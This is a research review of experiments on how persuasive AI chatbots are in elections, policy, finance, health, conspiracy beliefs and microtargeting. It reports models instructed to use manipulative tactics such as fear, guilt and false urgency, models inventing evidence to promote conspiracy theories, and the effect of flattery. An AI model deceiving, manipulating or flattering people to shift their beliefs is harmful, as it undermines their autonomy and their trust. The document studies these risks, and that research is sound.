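Participants had probably never thought much about many of the 707 issues. Opinions about presidential candidates ought to be harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other), then talked to a chatbot that backed one of the two.

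These election experiments had no neutral control group, so the effects below are the gaps between people who talked to opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, the figures are for chatbots given the standard instructions. The last row comes from a related experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and covers only the 193 participants without extreme views.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots |
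| --- | --- | --- |
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | 501 | 22.7 points |

Most of the change came from people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot backed, since supporters had little room to move. Waldron reports that in the US, chatbots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opponents moved about 10 points. Stated voting intentions also changed. In Canada, people who had talked to the chatbot backing Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to the rival chatbot, though nobody checked how they actually voted.

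The pattern fits the idea that settled opinions are harder to change. Voters already knew Harris and Trump well, while probably few people in Massachusetts had a long-held view on an advisory board for psychedelics. Participants with strong views on the ballot measure had a real control group, whose chatbot tried to persuade them that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents moved about 15 points towards legalisation and strong supporters about 6 points away from it. But there were only 99 strong opponents, so the 15-point figure is uncertain by almost 9 points either way.

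In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate were less accurate. The gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point scale in the US, but only about 2 in Canada and 6 in Poland under the standard instructions. Twelve other models showed the same tendency when Lin and colleagues had them write opening replies to the American participants.

An AI model also did the fact-checking here. It gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's openness, so a low score can mean that a passage was one-sided opinion rather than false. However, a panel of Democrats and Republicans agreed, on average, with the model's rating of all 80 statements they reviewed.

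### Against campaign advertisements

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but those advertisements reached different people in different years. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out this weakness and try to fix it by testing advertisements and chatbots side by side. Their two experiments included 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

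In the first, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, none of which refused to try to persuade them. A control group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. These figures count people who ended up in favour, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

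This is good evidence for four models on one issue. The researchers had planned a second comparison with a video opposing a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced it with a blank page, so they had to use an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 percentage points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment tested Grok 4 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, but included no advertisement.

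The conversations also required much more attention than the video. The typical conversation in the first experiment ran to seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted no more than a minute. A campaign could therefore still make better use of a voter's time with an advertisement, especially if the voter won't spend more than a minute on it.

### Against skilled people

Human persuaders are a closer comparison because they can hold the same conversation. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues matched participants with a person or a leading AI model without telling them which. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies.

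| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI beat the debaters even though the researchers had tried to give them a good chance of winning. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn a bonus for each conversation as well as a top prize of £1,000.

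For the coaching, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The gap narrowed by more than the table shows, because the 4.6 uses the AI's average over three experiments. Measured against the AI's performance in the first experiment alone, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

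The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none had a larger effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much. The ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the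 difference of nearly 15p between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

The contest took place in writing, which suits an AI, and the software didn't let anyone paste in prepared text. A canvasser might do better on a doorstep. But campaigns already send billions of text messages in an election cycle, and an AI could most easily replace people in this kind of work.

### How long the effect lasts

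Most of the effect wears off. A month after the levers study's first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The 2026 team contacted participants from its first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A separate follow-up of the donation experiment found no remaining effect on giving after about four and a half months.

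Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in US candidate preference lasted more than a month, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They found that each point of change in a person's rating during the experiment went with about a third of a point of change from the starting rating at the follow-up. An inaccurate first rating would produce some of the same pattern. Someone who clicked 60 but meant 65 would seem to have moved by 5 points in both later surveys, whatever the chatbot had said, and the researchers' adjustment for the first rating wouldn't fully remove this error. When they directly compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, about 26% of the original gap remained, which could easily be due to chance.

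A shift of a few points that lasts for months would still help a campaign in a close election. But given how fast the effect fades, a campaign would probably do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, or to repeat them. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effect of repeated conversations.

### Why it works

The researchers think the AI had an advantage over people because it made far more checkable claims. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To test this explanation, the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, with replies of around 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

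The number of claims also predicts which persuaders do well when their pace isn't restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, and after controlling for it, the AI persuaders had no further detectable advantage. The relationship was weaker in the levers study, where the number of claims explained 44% of the variation across all the conditions.

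Those are correlations, and persuaders who make many claims may be better in other ways. Lin's team therefore told some chatbots, chosen at random, not to use specific facts. The gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. This is the most direct evidence that the facts themselves help persuade people.

Chatbots that argued without facts were told to be just as respectful as the others but lost more than half of their effect, which also counts against politeness as the main explanation. The first version of Lin's paper had linked persuasion to polite, fact-based and personalised arguments. But Nai and Vargiu wrote in their referee report on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that it was unsurprising that the chatbots were respectful and fact-based, because they had been instructed to be.

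The slowed-down AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed version even though their conversations were almost the same length, averaging 6.4 and 6.5 turns, so conversation length doesn't explain the difference.

Trust is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it probably makes the facts more effective. In Canada, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, according to an exploratory analysis by Lin's team. But deference to AI can't be the full explanation. If people simply deferred to machines, the AI's advantage should depend on their knowing that they were talking to one, yet the 2026 participants weren't told. Waldron also describes an experiment in which an AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert, although people may defer to experts too.

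Making the AI write like a human changed the length of its replies, the waiting time and the number of claims at once, so we can't be sure that the claims made the difference. Participants' ratings of the slower AI's arguments and of how much they learned from it both fell by about 12 points. But their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt also fell, by about 6 or 7 points. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may have bored them.

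The other problem is that asking a model for facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as the levers study and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 and raised Claude's and Grok's by less than one point each. The instruction may be a poor way to get useful claims out of some models, or more information may stop helping beyond some point.

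It is also unclear why making more claims should persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a given reader. People might also take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong without weighing its contents, which would be closer to the "overload" tactic than to rational persuasion. The 2026 participants were poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

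### Paid to talk

Researchers paid the participants in all of these experiments, and the conversation was part of the job. In the levers study, people could leave after two turns without losing their fee. They stayed for seven on average, but they had already signed up for a survey and set aside the time. Another referee suspected that people willing to spend several minutes chatting with an AI are also more open to its arguments. Participants in Lin's experiments knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have put them on their guard or made them more willing to play along.

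A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot without being paid. If one in a hundred of the voters it contacts agrees to a ten-minute conversation about policy, and the conversation moves each of them by 10 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.1 points, before any of it fades. The people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be the ones who already have firm opinions.

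This limit applies less to the owners of popular assistants. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. But they mostly come to ask their own questions rather than to hear a case for one side, so the effect of a ten-minute argument is a poor guide to what an owner could achieve by slipping opinions into ordinary answers.

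## Whether falsehoods and manipulative tactics persuade better than facts

The levers study found that chatbots were often less accurate when they were more persuasive, so honest persuaders might be at a disadvantage. To test this, researchers have to change how honest a chatbot is and measure the effect on its influence. They have done so by telling models to use manipulative tactics and by giving them permission to lie. A persuader can manipulate without lying, for example by using true claims to frighten people, and can also lie in a calm, friendly message.

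### Telling a chatbot to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative tactics with the model Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in half of the conversations and not to deceive in the other half.

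The researchers used two measures, which stand in for process harm and outcome harm:

- Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying another group, casting doubt on other people or institutions, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.
- Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or took an action after talking to the chatbot than after reading the cards.

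The actions involved small sums of money. In the US version, participants could sign a petition on the policy and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

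Gemini used the tactics in 30.3% of its replies on policy when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. In the table, "switched" includes only people who started out preferring the option that the chatbot or cards argued against.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Information cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
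| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The gap in how many people switched sides was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the tactics may have helped a little. A small gain is presumably less than a persuader would hope for from tripling the rate of manipulation.

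The chatbots had their largest effects in finance, perhaps because a conversation helps people with technical details more than cards do. There, the instruction to manipulate made the chatbot more effective on one measure. Among people who already preferred the fund the chatbot was promoting, 49% of those who used the version told to manipulate moved at least half of their remaining money into it, compared with 42% for the covert-goal version and 17% for the cards.

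The strongest evidence that manipulative tactics persuade better comes from health, where the manipulative chatbot got 55% of people to switch and the covert-goal one got 41%, no better than the cards. However, the covert-goal chatbot was unusually bad at discussing health. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and more than 4 for both versions in the other two domains. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its script. They counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how often the model used them in the health ones.

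Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, even though fewer of them became more convinced of what they already believed. These differences don't show that manipulation works differently in India, because the comparison pooled the experimental conditions and Indian participants considered different policies and funds. They may just have been more willing to sign up or pay.

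### Why counting tactics is a poor forecast

The policy results suggest that developers can't estimate a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases in its replies, though this would cost much less than recruiting thousands of people. The results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it vilified a group or cast doubt on others. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

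The rate of manipulative replies also depends on who the model is talking to. When the researchers replaced the participants with an AI playing their part, the rate rose to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and to 22.3% when it was given only the goal. The rate was 1.9% when the model had neither and was just supposed to help the simulated person decide. So giving a model something to promote seems to produce some manipulation by itself, even when the model is also told not to deceive.

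An AI model did the counting, and its reliability is uncertain. It agreed with outside experts on 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts and the other human raters agreed with each other slightly less often than expected by chance. The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% probably reflects a real difference, but I wouldn't put much weight on either figure by itself.

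The small stakes also limit the findings on efficacy. Someone deciding what to do with their savings might be harder to persuade than someone staking a dollar, or easier to frighten. The researchers couldn't ethically test this by causing serious harm.

### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether truth has an advantage, because most of them are false and many people have a view on them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments. The effect had not faded after two months, unlike most of the political persuasion described in the previous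 section.

To find out why this works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. It worked about as well when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or instructed the model to inform rather than persuade. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, which reduced the drop to 3.8 points.

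The model instead turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Across conversations, people's beliefs fell further when the model used more evidence and cited more sources, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. Appealing to empathy isn't necessarily manipulative, but these results suggest that emotional appeals are a weak substitute for evidence. The experiments could detect only large differences, so rapport or a neutral image may still help a little.

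None of this shows that evidence has to be true to persuade. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

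In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, but the standard deviation was small because the researchers admitted only people in the middle of the scale. The experiment also had no neutral control group, but this probably matters little, because people who discussed an unrelated topic in *Just the Facts* moved by only 1.4 points.

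The truth did produce large changes more often. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. But participants thought the chatbot promoting the theory had better arguments and more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. That may be because they had chosen theories they already found partly believable, so this chatbot was agreeing with them.

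OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant who was unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour went from 49% to 99% confident in the theory after the model supplied fabricated evidence.

### How much the lies contribute

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8%. The chatbot now raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points. When it argued against them, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

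In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which explains part of the overall fall. In the rest, the model kept 64% of the effect it had without the truth rule, so lies seem to account for about a third of the effect. Their share may be higher, since the theories the model still defended presumably had more true material to support them.

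Whether lying helps a persuader therefore depends on how strong the honest case is. Someone with plenty of true evidence loses little by using only that, as the results for arguing against theories show. Someone promoting a falsehood gains from lying but can still do fairly well without it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could persuade people better than accurate ones.

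Misleading people with true statements, as the one-sided tram chatbot could, is usually called paltering. When the ordinary GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, almost the same as the overall average. The fact-checker had rated 91% of the theories themselves as false. Checking the accuracy of each sentence would catch very little paltering.

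A higher share of false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive either. The fourth experiment tested four leading models of early 2026, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The models differ in many other ways and the margins of error overlap, so the results don't show that false claims reduce persuasion, but they give no sign that the models with the most false claims persuade best.

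The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. But such a model protects people only from operators who depend on it, and someone can remove a model's safeguards, as happened in the first experiment.

### Correction and sharing

Correction worked very well. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% belief in the theory about aircraft trails ended at 10%.

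The correction arrived within minutes, came with an admission of deceit, and used a full transcript of what the first chatbot had said. Someone misled in a private conversation usually gets none of these. The result shows that the new beliefs weren't hard to correct, but not how many would last without a correction.

People in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After people heard the case against the theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with any of the models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may worry about looking foolish. This reluctance would hinder an operator who needs converts to spread the message, although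 nobody in the experiment actually posted anything. It wouldn't matter to an operator who only wants a private vote or a sale.

### The cost of being wrong

Liars might also lose influence as people learn not to trust them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered each puzzle, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had chosen.

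When people were unsure of their answer, the adviser was no more persuasive when arguing for the truth. GPT-4.5 persuaded them 82% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer and 76% when arguing for a right one, a difference that could be due to chance. The truth mattered more when people were confident. In a later experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of confident participants when arguing for right answers but only 33% when arguing for wrong ones, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. Arguing for something false seems to make the AI less persuasive by a smaller margin than it does people, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

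Another experiment tested whether an AI adviser becomes less persuasive after giving wrong answers. On the last puzzle, the AI tried to talk people out of a correct answer that they felt sure about. Among people who had been shown the right answer after each earlier puzzle, 67% gave in to an adviser that had always been right, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among people who had not been shown the answers, 38% gave in to the reliable adviser and 48% to the unreliable one, but the difference was not significant.

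So people held a bad record against the adviser only when they could see it. Voters seldom learn quickly and beyond dispute whether a political claim is true, and a bad investment can take years to fail. People who notice the errors may still not recognize the deceit. In the first experiment, participants who saw the right answers noticed that the unreliable adviser was usually wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been instructed to mislead them.

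Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the style of argument most associated with success. The DeepMind researchers didn't include flattery in the eight tactics they counted, so a model could flatter people in every conversation and still be scored as non-manipulative.

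## Tailoring messages to individuals and groups

Microtargeting is the campaigners' term for choosing or writing different messages for different people according to what the sender knows about them. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million people to aim advertisements at voters in the 2016 US presidential election. The firm's chief executive boasted of swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes these claims as most likely exaggerated. Language models have revived concern about microtargeting because they can write a separate message for every voter.

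Microtargeting has four steps, and AI doesn't cheapen them equally:

1. Collect data. A campaign might hold voter records, shopping histories or social media posts. AI makes it much cheaper to use text that nobody has time to read. In one surveillance case that Anthropic describes, someone uploaded batches of social media posts and had Claude turn them into records of people's locations, demographics and political leanings.
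2. Infer a trait or concern. Software could do this before chatbots existed. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a program judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did.
3. Write a message to fit. This used to take a human writer for each version. A language model needs one line of instruction and a few seconds.
4. Deliver it. AI can run fake accounts and hold conversations cheaply, but an advertiser still has to pay for space, and a social network still decides who sees a post.

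The third step has changed most. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) got usable advertisements from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet". Teeny calls the result "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* But easier tailoring is useful only if tailored messages work better than untailored ones.

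### What targeting can add

A tailored message can change minds even if the tailoring contributed nothing, since a generic message might have done just as well. The gain from targeting is therefore a difference:

gain from targeting = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message for everyone

Suppose a campaign has two messages, A and B, and two groups of voters of equal size. The numbers below are invented and show how many points each message shifts support in each group.

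| | Effect of A on each group | Effect of B on each group | Best single message | Each group's best message | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups want different things | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 (either) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Groups respond alike | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3.5 | 3.5 (A) | 3.75 | 0.25 |

Targeting helps only if different groups are more persuaded by different messages. If message A persuades every group better than message B, everyone should get A, even if some groups are easier to persuade than others. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites earlier work in which political messages moved very different people in broadly similar ways. If that is typical, most campaigns would gain little from targeting.

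The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to. If it makes mistakes equally often in both groups, targeting in the top row stops helping once the campaign puts half the voters in the wrong group. In the bottom row, targeting stops helping once a third are in the wrong group, and beyond that the campaign would do better to send everyone message A.

Targeting also lets a campaign send a message to some groups and nothing to others. If a message raises support by 4 points in one half of the audience and lowers it by 4 in the other, sending it to everyone achieves nothing on average, while sending it only to the first half yields an average gain of 2 points. So targeting is especially useful for messages that a campaign wouldn't want everyone to see. An extreme example is an advertisement that discourages the other side's supporters from voting. *Targeted digital voter suppression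 efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) warns that research on average effects can miss what such campaigns do to particular groups.

Before language models were used to tailor messages, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring in almost exactly the sense defined above. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people, for campaigns about a US immigration bill and a universal basic income. They then showed over 5,000 other people either the best single advertisement, a random one, or one that a computer model had picked to suit them. Picking by a single characteristic, such as party, worked as much as 70% better than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing, and the gain differed a lot between the two policies.

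That is a large advantage, comparable to the 60% in the top row of the table. But Tappin's team matched advertisements to people using thousands of measured reactions, whereas a language model usually has only a description of the reader to work from.

### The first tests of AI-written messages

The early experiments used models that are now long out of date, and they reached opposite conclusions.

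Matz and colleagues ran seven small studies with 1,788 people. In most of them, GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote messages for different personalities or moral outlooks, and the researchers checked whether people preferred the messages that matched their own personality or outlook. Extraverts and curious people liked advertisements written for people like them, but matching on agreeableness made no difference. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

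Only the final study compared personalised messages with generic ones. The researchers already knew the personalities of 297 participants, so ChatGPT could write for each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and could have been due to chance. ChatGPT wrote the generic advertisements from a request for only "a short ad", and the generic Rome example in the paper is noticeably shorter than the three personalised ones printed beside it, so some of the $117 difference may have come from a fuller description of Rome.

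Simchon and colleagues found that British participants rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience, the personality trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. The matching effect was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the real advertisements, and it narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-3's.

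The researchers call these effects small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, perfectly matched advertisements would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than advertisements with a typical mismatch. Here, "persuade" means only that someone's rating of the advertisement rises past the middle of a five-point scale. The researchers did not measure whether participants' political views changed.

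Hackenburg and Margetts did measure participants' views. They recruited 8,587 Americans, collected ten facts about each one, including age, religion, occupation and party, and had GPT-4 write a 200-word argument on one of four issues while the participant waited. Some people received an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own facts. Others received one tailored to incorrect facts about them, or one written without any facts about them. A control group read no argument.

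| Argument | Average effect on support |
| --- | --- |
| Written to fit the reader | 4.83 points |
| Generic | 6.20 points |
| Written to fit someone else | 3.12 points |

Tailoring didn't help. The tailored arguments did slightly worse than the generic ones, although chance could explain the difference. Knowing more about the reader didn't help either, since each extra fact added about 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

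By the formula above, the gain from targeting is never negative, because a campaign can always send every group the same message. The measured gain can still fall below zero, because GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to each reader and may have guessed badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have reduced people to stereotypes of their group. Matz's team found a related problem when they gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile, as it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the person.

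### Debates and later experiments

A written message can't respond to its reader, so personal information might be more useful in a conversation. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

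People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had an estimated 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side afterwards than people who debated a human with no personal information. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without.

The experiment was too small to settle whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, since only 150 people debated each version. The 2025 paper concluded that they did, but its direct comparison of the two versions contained a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a margin running from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. One version clearly beat humans and the other didn't,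 but this doesn't prove that the two versions differ. The original result has been withdrawn, so the 2025 paper does not prove that personalisation works.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared messages and conversations in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle political topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view through a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons to reconsider. Most versions moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring gave no clear advantage, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points.

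Argyle's team also had a model summarise the central argument of each message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in wording, but their summaries largely overlapped. The team took this as a sign of a clean experiment. It may also explain the result, because a message that makes the same case in slightly different words is unlikely to persuade people who resisted the original.

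They could have missed a gain smaller than 1.5 points, such as the 0.4 points that the levers study found in its far larger set of conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that the effect in the levers study was small whether the researchers personalised the chatbot through its instructions or through training.

Results for charitable giving are more mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised, generic and wrongly personalised donation appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper's explanation is that the human writers in the second study were addressing people like themselves, whereas those in the first had to write for several groups. That might explain better human-written appeals, but not any improvement in the AI-written ones. The wrongly personalised appeals did worst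 in both studies.

### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | What the message was fitted to | What it was compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matz and colleagues, final study | One personality trait | A plain generic advertisement | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Yes for Rome, unclear for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | An advertisement that suited the reader less well | Ratings | Slightly, with ChatGPT |
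| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal facts | A generic argument | Support for a policy | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | GPT-4 without those facts | Agreement after a debate | Unclear |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and views | A generic argument | Change in policy views | Not detectably |

The choice of comparison probably matters most. In Hackenburg and Margetts's results on support for NATO, tailored arguments had an effect of 5.6 points, against 1.0 for arguments tailored to the wrong person and 8.4 for generic ones, and both differences were statistically significant. Researchers who had compared only matched and mismatched messages, as Simchon's team did, would have reported that tailoring worked very well. But a campaign deciding whether to use personal data needs to know how tailored messages compare with generic ones, and on this issue it would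 have done better without the data.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, because people may admire a message written for someone like them without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size means ratings account for only about 17% of the variation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Even in Matz's studies, the effect on willingness to pay was weaker than the effect on ratings, and it was no longer statistically significant when each participant saw only one message per topic.

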